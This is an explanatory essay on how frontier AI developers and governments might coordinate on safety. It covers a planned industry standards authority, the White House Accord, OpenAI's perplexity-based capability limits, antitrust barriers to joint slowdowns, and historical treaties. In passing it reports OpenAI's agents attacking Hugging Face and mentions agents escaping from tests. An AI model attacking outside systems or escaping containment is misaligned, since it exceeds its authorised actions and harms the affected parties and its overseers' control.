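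李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* summarizes that report in detail in Chinese. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which would fill a large gap in the White House and Seoul commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had enough resources.

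The three companies originally wanted a body with public authority. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved, which left them with a purely private body.

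The first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were still undecided. Limiting the group to the three recent leaders makes agreement easier, but it leaves out the developers close behind them.

The candidates for leading roles in the planned standards authority included people from both parties, such as Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Well-known outsiders might give the authority some independence from the companies that pay for it, but they would need the power to act on a bad test result.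 Its enforcement powers were still undecided, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

In early December 2026 the authority is best treated as a plan, although one news aggregator claims that it has already launched. The Information gave only a target date, and on 30 November OpenAI still described shared standards as something for developers to establish. OpenAI also complained then that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It would be unlikely to write that if it had already founded a working standards body with its two main rivals.

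### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the public-private regulator. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. A company tracks whether its models behave as intended, for example whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the team, and an independent committee of the board reads the reports and makes the company fix the problems.

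The Accord has no formal enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials and company representatives agreed on dates, which The Standard lists:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put the internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are in force, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

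Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as nonbinding, but a promise with a date is easier to check than most of those made since 2023. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The auditor's quality will be harder to judge, because each company chooses its own auditor and the reports go to its own board. Rivals who never see one another's audits can't use them to decide whether to keep cooperating. At the nuclear operators' institute, by contrast, every chief executive heard every plant's grade.

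The Accord also does not limit the pace of development. A company could meet all of the deadlines while training its next model as fast as its data centers allow.

A broken promise may carry some legal risk even without enforcement clauses. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and Baker Botts reports that the agency has opened an investigation of leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised its audits and never carried them out might therefore face FTC action. Vague promises carry less of this risk, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer them.

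Another set of promises followed within days. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which call for a "human-centred approach" to AI. King Charles III had invited the participants to Scotland two months earlier. The companies evidently find it easy to agree on principles. The West Basin's pumpers took far longer to reach agreement, but they had to decide how to divide an actual cut in pumping.

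### Pauses that nobody negotiated

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before releasing it. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports.

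Each company decided alone what to stop and when to start again, and neither made its pause depend on the other's, so these pauses shouldn't be counted as a joint slowdown. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to stop even if it had no competitors. The pauses show that a leading company can withstand a delay of some weeks, but not that it would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

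An agreed pause would differ in that a company would stop work because of a rival's test result. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed such a pause, which Felstead summarizes, but no developer has signed anything like it. Under their design, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops further work on it and the other developers hear about the failure. They then pause work on similar models while researchers study the problem and find a remedy. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

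Parallel pauses might still lead to an agreement. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI responds with a delay of its own, each learns something about the other's intentions, as farmers sharing a canal do. But each would have to know when the other had really stopped. They would also need to pause comparable work, since a gap in testing sets a company back much less than a missed training run.

### A limit measured in perplexity

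OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a limit on capability itself. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still monitor what the model is doing. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

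OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each of them 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4.

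This measure suits a pacing rule because a developer could often tell before starting a training run whether the model would cross the rule's threshold, whereas with a test of hacking ability it might find out only afterwards. Perplexity falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller training runs.

However, two companies' perplexities are not directly comparable, because their models may split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while a rival's splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. The first model's predictions leave $250\times\log_2 8=750$ bits of uncertainty about the passage, and the rival's leave $200\times\log_2 12\approx 717$, so the rival's model predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity. The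 companies could instead compare bits per character on the same text, but the text would have to be kept secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

More seriously, perplexity can miss much of what makes a model dangerous. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to carry out long tasks and use tools. This can make it a much better hacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A perplexity limit alone would push developers to put their effort into this later training, just as a limit on the number of fishing boats encourages people to build bigger ones. OpenAI's other evaluations would have to detect the resulting gains in ability, and OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take judgment.

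OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time despite the commercial sensitivity, a modest unilateral concession. It has not proposed a monitor, a penalty, or a number for the first threshold. Publishing the figures also lets rivals see how close they are. In one of the models by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge made the race more dangerous.

### What the promises commit anyone to

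| Arrangement | Who is bound | Who monitors | What a breach costs | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, voluntarily | No appointed monitor | Mainly bad publicity | Any company can withdraw |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six members | No inspectors | Mainly standing among members | The members |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, voluntarily | Each company checks itself | Mainly bad publicity | Each company writes its own thresholds |
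| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators | A damaging report | Each company |
| Standards authority, planned | Undecided beyond the three founders | Certified auditors, perhaps also the authority | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | Bad publicity, possibly legal trouble | Presumably the companies and the White House |
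| OpenAI's capability limits, proposed | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Monitoring has improved the most. In 2023 companies promised to test their own models, and by the end of 2026 one company had outsiders working in its offices and six had promised to hire auditors. Penalties have hardly changed, and no arrangement in the table includes a fine, a suspension or anything else that resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

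The small number of companies has probably helped them talk. Three of them could begin private discussions about a standards body, and their chief executives could answer one another within a day. But a government or a king convened the talks behind most of the promises that many companies signed, and those three had hoped for a government partner. This looks more like the groundwater pumpers, who organized with a court behind them, than like villagers writing their own rules, although the AI companies were invited to talks without a court behind them.

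Supporters can reasonably say that the companies are still at an early stage. Alanya's fishers spent over a decade on their rotation, and a voluntary promise can become a habit or a law. Amodei also believes that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, developers can improve their safety without any agreement. That seems plausible for using evaluators, who cost little compared with a training run, but less so for a long delay, which some recruits would see as a reason to work elsewhere.

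Critics raise different objections. Bill Gates says that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organization. Nadella, who supports outside auditors, insists that a handful of entities cannot control the frontier. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, goes furthest. In a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who gets to write them, and accuses the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

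## Competition law and the right to make joint rules

Ostrom's seventh design principle is that outside governments leave users free to make their own rules. Herders who agree to graze fewer cows seldom face legal action for it, because shoppers can buy milk from thousands of other farms. But if the leading AI developers agree to hold back their best models, customers may find nothing as good elsewhere. The small number of developers makes an agreement easier to reach, but also makes it look more like a cartel.

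US agencies measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares, so a market with $n$ equal firms scores $10{,}000/n$. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. A market of equal firms exceeds that cutoff if it has five or fewer, since five firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. Courts do not apply this cutoff to agreements between rivals, but they often consider how much of the market the parties control.

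Competitors can also break competition law by using enforcement methods that worked in the villages Ostrom studied. In the 1930s, American dressmakers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies. The guild inspected the shops, audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the guild, partly because it acted as an "extra-governmental agency".

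### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

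Courts condemn some agreements between rivals outright, or "per se", such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or simply restrict output. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement harmed competition, and the defendants can't justify it by its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing how much they harm competition with how much they benefit it.

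Neither approach leaves much room for the argument that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against one another on price because it feared cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense and said only Congress could decide whether competition in a particular industry was bad for the public. AI developers who defended a slowdown by saying that competition leads to unsafe AI would be making nearly the same argument.

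Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down alone, even if it hopes that its rivals will follow. But in the market experiment by Huck and colleagues, groups of four or five firms never managed to limit output without talking. Among half a dozen developers, an agreement is therefore more likely to work than separate restraint, but it is legally dangerous under US law.

### Tests, incident reports and slowdowns

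Courts would probably judge shared safety tests under the rule of reason, because customers benefit from knowing which models are safe. But companies might design a test to exclude a rival. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers weren't immune from antitrust law. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary, similarly warns that an AI company helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

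Incident reports would probably get the same treatment. A developer that tells its rivals how an agent escaped from a test helps them prevent similar escapes. But if the report also includes the release date or price of the developer's next model, the rivals could use that information to compete less, particularly when there are only a few of them. An independent body could remove such details before passing the reports on.

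An agreement to slow development is much riskier. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as a restriction of output and condemn it outright, whatever its safety benefits. The developers could reply that a temporary limit is a necessary part of a wider safety project, and that courts should hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without studying its effects. A court that accepted this would apply the rule of reason, but the developers would still have to show benefits to competition, not just to public safety. According to Holland & Knight, they would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own development schedule.

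The nearest precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled before trial without admitting guilt. The case also raises the concern that a few companies that can agree on a common pace may use it to delay safety improvements.

### What the law on joint research protects

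The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection when they do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who wins a lawsuit over what they disclosed can recover only actual losses, not three times as much.

Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month each, and a jury finds that an illegal agreement made a year's subscription worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $120 million. Ordinary antitrust law would triple that to $360 million, and a single defendant could have to pay all of it.

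A joint project to find dangerous behavior in models could qualify, but a pacing agreement almost certainly wouldn't. The act excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction is necessary to protect the venture's secrets. The act also protects organizations that write standards, provided they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. But the limit on damages covers the organization, not the companies that help write the standards and stand to profit from them. A standards authority run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might therefore be better protected than the companies themselves.

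Guidelines from 2000, which the government withdrew in December 2024, told companies which collaborations it would normally leave alone. For joint research, one test was whether at least three comparable research efforts remained outside the group. If all eight developers within 8 points of the top score counted as comparable, three of them could have worked together under this test, but six could not, because only two would be left. A pacing agreement needs nearly every developer, so it could hardly have passed. The guidelines also gave no protection to agreements that are illegal per se. *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued them by July.

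### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

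The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

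Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists of what the companies said in public. It includes Amodei's essay, the favorable replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day, and the employees' July statement. The complaint also quotes Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs can argue that the companies knew about the legal problem and went ahead anyway.

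The weakest part of the case is the evidence of an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to describe facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough alone. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, but that doesn't by itself slow anyone down. None of the replies on 12 September set a limit, a date or a penalty. Amodei also asked for government action, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask for it. Still, companies can collude in public. In 1990 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a case against oil companies to continue, partly because their public price announcements could have helped them coordinate.

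The subscribers also have to show that they were harmed. OpenAI's first pause after the Hugging Face attack came before the alleged agreement, and Anthropic announced its delay more than two months after the suit. To calculate damages, a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without an agreement. The subscribers would need less evidence to get an order against future coordination, since a threat of harm can be enough.

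The latest reported ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether the companies agreed on anything. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. By 16 November the judge had denied the request to separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that, in a different case, a California judge threw out an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft. That claim concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing, so its dismissal is weak evidence about the slowdown suit.

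Even an unsuccessful suit could make cooperation harder. Companies that may slow down only if others slow down too need to tell one another so, but their lawyers now have a good reason to advise against it.

### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies. He wrote that it wouldn't have to take part, but it would at least have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Chris Lehane of OpenAI also said the companies could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today.

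Both companies could be right, because they seem to be talking about different activities. Lehane's view is reasonable for shared tests and incident reports. But Miller (2026) describes Amodei as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and those discussions would be hard to defend without an exemption.

The White House or the Justice Department could grant the companies a waiver promising not to prosecute, but neither could stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress could have given the companies a secure defense against a suit like the one in September.

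### Who would gain from an exemption

Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust exemption would mainly help the companies that are already ahead, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic, which proposed the slowdown, is winning the race.

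The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford the rules that Amodei favors. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about twice the entire 2010 budget of the nuclear operators' institute. A start-up could hardly spend that much, though a law could demand less from small developers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process for generic drugs that is designed by the makers of the original drugs and costs so much that no generics reach the market.

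These critics are more convincing about rules for the whole industry than about a limit that only the leaders accept, because such a limit would help smaller rivals catch up. But a pacing agreement that leaves those rivals out won't work for long. Including them would make the agreement more effective and would also give the leaders more opportunity to protect themselves from competition.

The argument for an exemption is that without one, companies can't enforce a joint limit. A court won't enforce an illegal contract, so a developer that kept its promise couldn't sue one that didn't. If the others jointly cut off the cheater's access to cloud computing, they might be guilty of an illegal boycott, as the dressmakers were. Each could still respond on its own by speeding up, but that would restart the race. Developers would need legal protection to use the kind of penalties Ostrom found in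 the villages she studied, which start small and rise.

### Ways to make a joint limit lawful

The government could convene the talks, but its presence alone wouldn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, and held that even tacit approval from officials would not have protected them. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it allows competitors to make agreements for national defense under government supervision and gives them a legal defense if someone sues. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A pacing agreement would be an unusual use of the law, and Trump dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax" in September.

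Congress could also create a safe harbor, a list of activities that companies may carry out together without breaking antitrust law. It did this in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The International Center for Law & Economics has suggested a threshold of 25 percent market share for research collaborations, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*. Such a threshold might help small developers work together, but the leaders would probably exceed it. A safe harbor for pacing would have to allow a large combined share and limit abuse in other ways, such as by banning any discussion of prices and expiring after a few years.

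An independent standards body could test models and publish requirements while each company decides for itself what to build. This would reduce the legal risk, but companies could still race each other between tests. If the body set binding limits on the pace of development, it would need public supervision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. The standards authority that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google plan to launch without government oversight couldn't defend itself on that ground.

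A government could avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself. In 1997, four companies that fished for Pacific whiting agreed to divide the catch so they could stop racing one another for it. The Justice Department said it had no plans to challenge the agreement, since regulators had already fixed the total catch and the agreement would let the companies fish more efficiently. By November 2026 Amodei was also proposing legislation that would include speed limits and pacing, which companies could obey without having to make an agreement with their rivals.

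A court could impose a limit too. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that on 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes that their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The companies also face a suit for allegedly slowing down together. The nonprofits' suit is closer to the groundwater cases, where the threat of a judge's ruling made pumpers negotiate, but those courts had established water rights to work from.

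### How European law differs

EU law explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development, but it can exempt agreements whose benefits are large enough. The restriction must be necessary, consumers must get a fair share of the benefits, and some competition must remain. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers with over 90 percent of the market to agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines. It counted the benefit to society of less pollution as well as the savings on electricity bills. AI developers could similarly argue that their customers would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, though the reduction in risk would be much harder to estimate than electricity use.

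The Commission can also be strict. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. A developer that feared a similar fine would have a reason to report a pacing agreement before its partners did. An American exemption wouldn't remove that risk, because EU law also applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect competition in Europe.

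## Agreements among a few states

No authority above the United States and China can make either keep a promise about AI. In *Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (1995), Robert Keohane, a political scientist who studies cooperation between states, and Elinor Ostrom brought together research on states and small communities because both often have to govern themselves. They point out that people in a village far from any official may be no more able than states to call on someone else to enforce their agreements. Villagers and states in this position therefore need rules that they find worth keeping without outside enforcement.

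But villagers can sometimes get help later, as the groundwater pumpers near Los Angeles did from the courts. Villagers also expect to deal with the same neighbors for decades, while a new president can drop a predecessor's diplomacy within weeks. Governments don't build most frontier AI themselves, so a state that promises restraint has to make its companies comply.

### Two states or many

States often care about both what they gain and how they compare with a rival, because a stronger rival may later use its advantage against them. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) showed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when more states are competing.

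Suppose a state values an agreement at

$$g-r\bar g,$$

where $g$ is its own gain, $\bar g$ is the average gain of the other states, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it cares about its relative position. An agreement gives the United States 4 and China 8, and both have an $r$ of 0.6. If they are the only states that matter, the agreement is worth $4-0.6\times 8=-0.8$ to the United States, which refuses although it would gain.

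If four equally powerful states that gain nothing from the agreement are added, the average gain of the five states other than the United States falls to 1.6. The agreement is then worth $4-0.6\times 1.6=3.04$ to the United States, so it accepts. China still gains more than the United States, but both gain more than the other four states.

Adding states doesn't always help. If all six joined and each of the others gained 8, the United States would refuse again. It would also refuse if it compared itself only with China, no matter how many smaller countries took part. The second case is probably closer to AI, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

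With only two states, the gains have to be fairly equal. In this example, the state that gains less must gain at least 60 percent as much as the other. Nobody can measure the benefits of slower AI development that precisely, so each government could easily believe the other was getting the better deal.

Some scholars doubt that additional states help as much as Snidal claimed. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument about relative gains. Snidal's result also depends on the kind of problem states face. Relative gains matter less if each state prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too, which might be true of governments that expect a race to end in disaster for both.

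The economist Scott Barrett studied a different obstacle, which is that states can benefit from a treaty without joining it. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose a state that holds back loses 10, and every state, including that one, gains 4. No state would hold back alone. If three states hold back together, each gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each gain only 8 and lose 10, so they would give up, and the state that left would end up with 0 instead of 2. But a fourth state would net 6 by joining and 12 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members, even if there are a hundred states and all of them would be far better off if everyone joined.

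If restraint were worth 6 to each state instead of 4, two states would be enough. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) likewise found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though three may be too many for some problems and 200 count as small for others. Both models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

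Having only two AI superpowers makes free-riding easier to deter, because either can end the agreement by leaving, but it also makes each more worried about the other's gains. Outsiders are a bigger threat in AI than in Barrett's models, because a country that ignores an AI treaty might overtake the members. A country that ignores a pollution treaty only gets cleaner air without helping to reduce pollution.

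### Four countries and the fur seals

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. On land, hunters could choose young males, which the herd could spare. Hunters at sea mostly killed females, whose pups then starved on shore, and many of the seals they shot sank before anyone could collect them. The number of seals breeding on Alaska's Pribilof Islands fell from around two million in the 1860s to fewer than 250,000 by 1911.

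The United States and Britain, which represented Canada, took their dispute over the seals to arbitration. In 1893 the arbitrators barred both countries' sealers from hunting within 60 miles of the Pribilofs. The agreement failed partly because it did not bind Japan, whose sealers arrived in the following decade and hunted much closer to the islands.

A wider agreement took years to negotiate. *North Pacific Sealing Convention* reports that the United States banned its own citizens from sealing at sea in 1897 and proposed a conference with Britain, Japan and Russia, which Britain declined to attend. According to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, Secretary of State John Hay helped draft a treaty in 1905 but died soon afterwards. The four countries signed a treaty in July 1911.

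The parties to the Fur Seal Convention banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea north of the 30th parallel and agreed that offending ships could be seized, according to The New Zealand Gazette's *Fur Seal Convention Text*. The ban left nearly all the hunting to the United States and Russia, which owned the main breeding islands. In compensation, the United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of the skins they took on land to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, so that they did not have to wait for the herd to recover.

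The treaty also discouraged newcomers. Members refused to import skins from seals killed at sea and closed their ports to ships that hunted seals there. Since London was the main market for sealskins, a fifth country's sealers would have had trouble finding buyers.

If a member broke the rules and the others could not settle the matter with it, any of them could end the treaty for everybody. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, which describes these terms mainly from a later version of the treaty, calls this a very strong punishment because every member would lose if open hunting resumed. Ending the treaty was much harsher than the small first fines in Ostrom's villages, but the four governments could make the threat credible because they all had something to lose.

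The Pribilof herd grew back to about two million by 1940. Japan then complained that so many seals were damaging its fisheries, and gave notice that it was withdrawing. According to the US Marine Mammal Commission, the treaty ended on 23 October 1941, less than seven weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Bad relations probably contributed to the withdrawal as much as the complaint about fisheries did. In 1957 Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States made a new agreement, the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which restored the 15 percent shares.

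The fur seal treaty was unusually successful. FAO quotes a 1984 assessment that the other international conservation agreements from before 1970 may have made little difference to fisheries and wildlife. Some of those agreements also had few members, so having few members was not enough to make an agreement succeed.

This kind of compensation would be difficult to copy for AI. The United States could offer China advanced chips or access to American models in return for slower AI development, but these would help China catch up, whereas sealskins had only monetary value to the countries that received them.

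### Five navies and the ships they forgot to count

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. They agreed on limits at a conference in Washington and signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. The treaty set the following limits on total tonnage.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
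|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

The countries scrapped dozens of ships, stopped building most battleships for ten years, and limited new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

The hardest part was Japan's share, a dispute about relative gains. Japanese planners believed an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's if Japan had 70 percent of America's tonnage, but 67 percent stronger if Japan had the 60 percent the Americans demanded. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic cables and knew its delegates would accept 60 percent if pressed. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain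 promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

The treaty stopped the battleship race, but it capped only the size of each cruiser, at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and not the number. Navies promptly began building cruisers close to that size. By 1930 Britain had built or started 15 of these heavy cruisers and Japan 12. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit in 1927. A treaty signed in London in 1930 allowed the United States 18, Britain 15 and Japan 12, but France and Italy did not accept its main limits.

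A limit on AI would probably shift competition in a similar way. If states capped the number of chips in large data centers, developers would have more reason to use smaller, scattered data centers or to find training methods that needed fewer chips. Negotiators would have to keep adding rules, and they might have less than eight years to do it.

Even violations involving ships could be hard to detect. The Washington treaty included no inspections, and Italy built cruisers more than 10 percent over the tonnage limit. Britain confirmed this in 1936, when an explosion forced one of them, the *Gorizia*, into the British dockyard at Gibraltar after almost five years in service.

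The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because of cheating. Japanese naval officers had always resented the 60 percent share, and nationalists gained power after Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded an equal share and, when the others refused, gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. The limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. A year later, Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship more than 80 percent heavier than the treaty would have allowed.

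A permanent limit on AI could cause similar resentment in China if it preserved America's lead, and it would be hard to win support for in Washington if it let China catch up. Both countries might find a short agreement with a fixed end date easier to accept, because neither would be agreeing to stay in second place permanently.

### Talks between the United States and China

US export controls have complicated talks between the United States and China on AI from the start. Officials first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, and a large American delegation went to Switzerland for talks the next year. The Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US limits on technology exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor,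 said Beijing tends to see American proposals to limit any capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by September the two governments had discussed AI in their trade negotiations. After a summit in Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

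The agreement leaves the difficult details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might otherwise mistake it for a deliberate attack.

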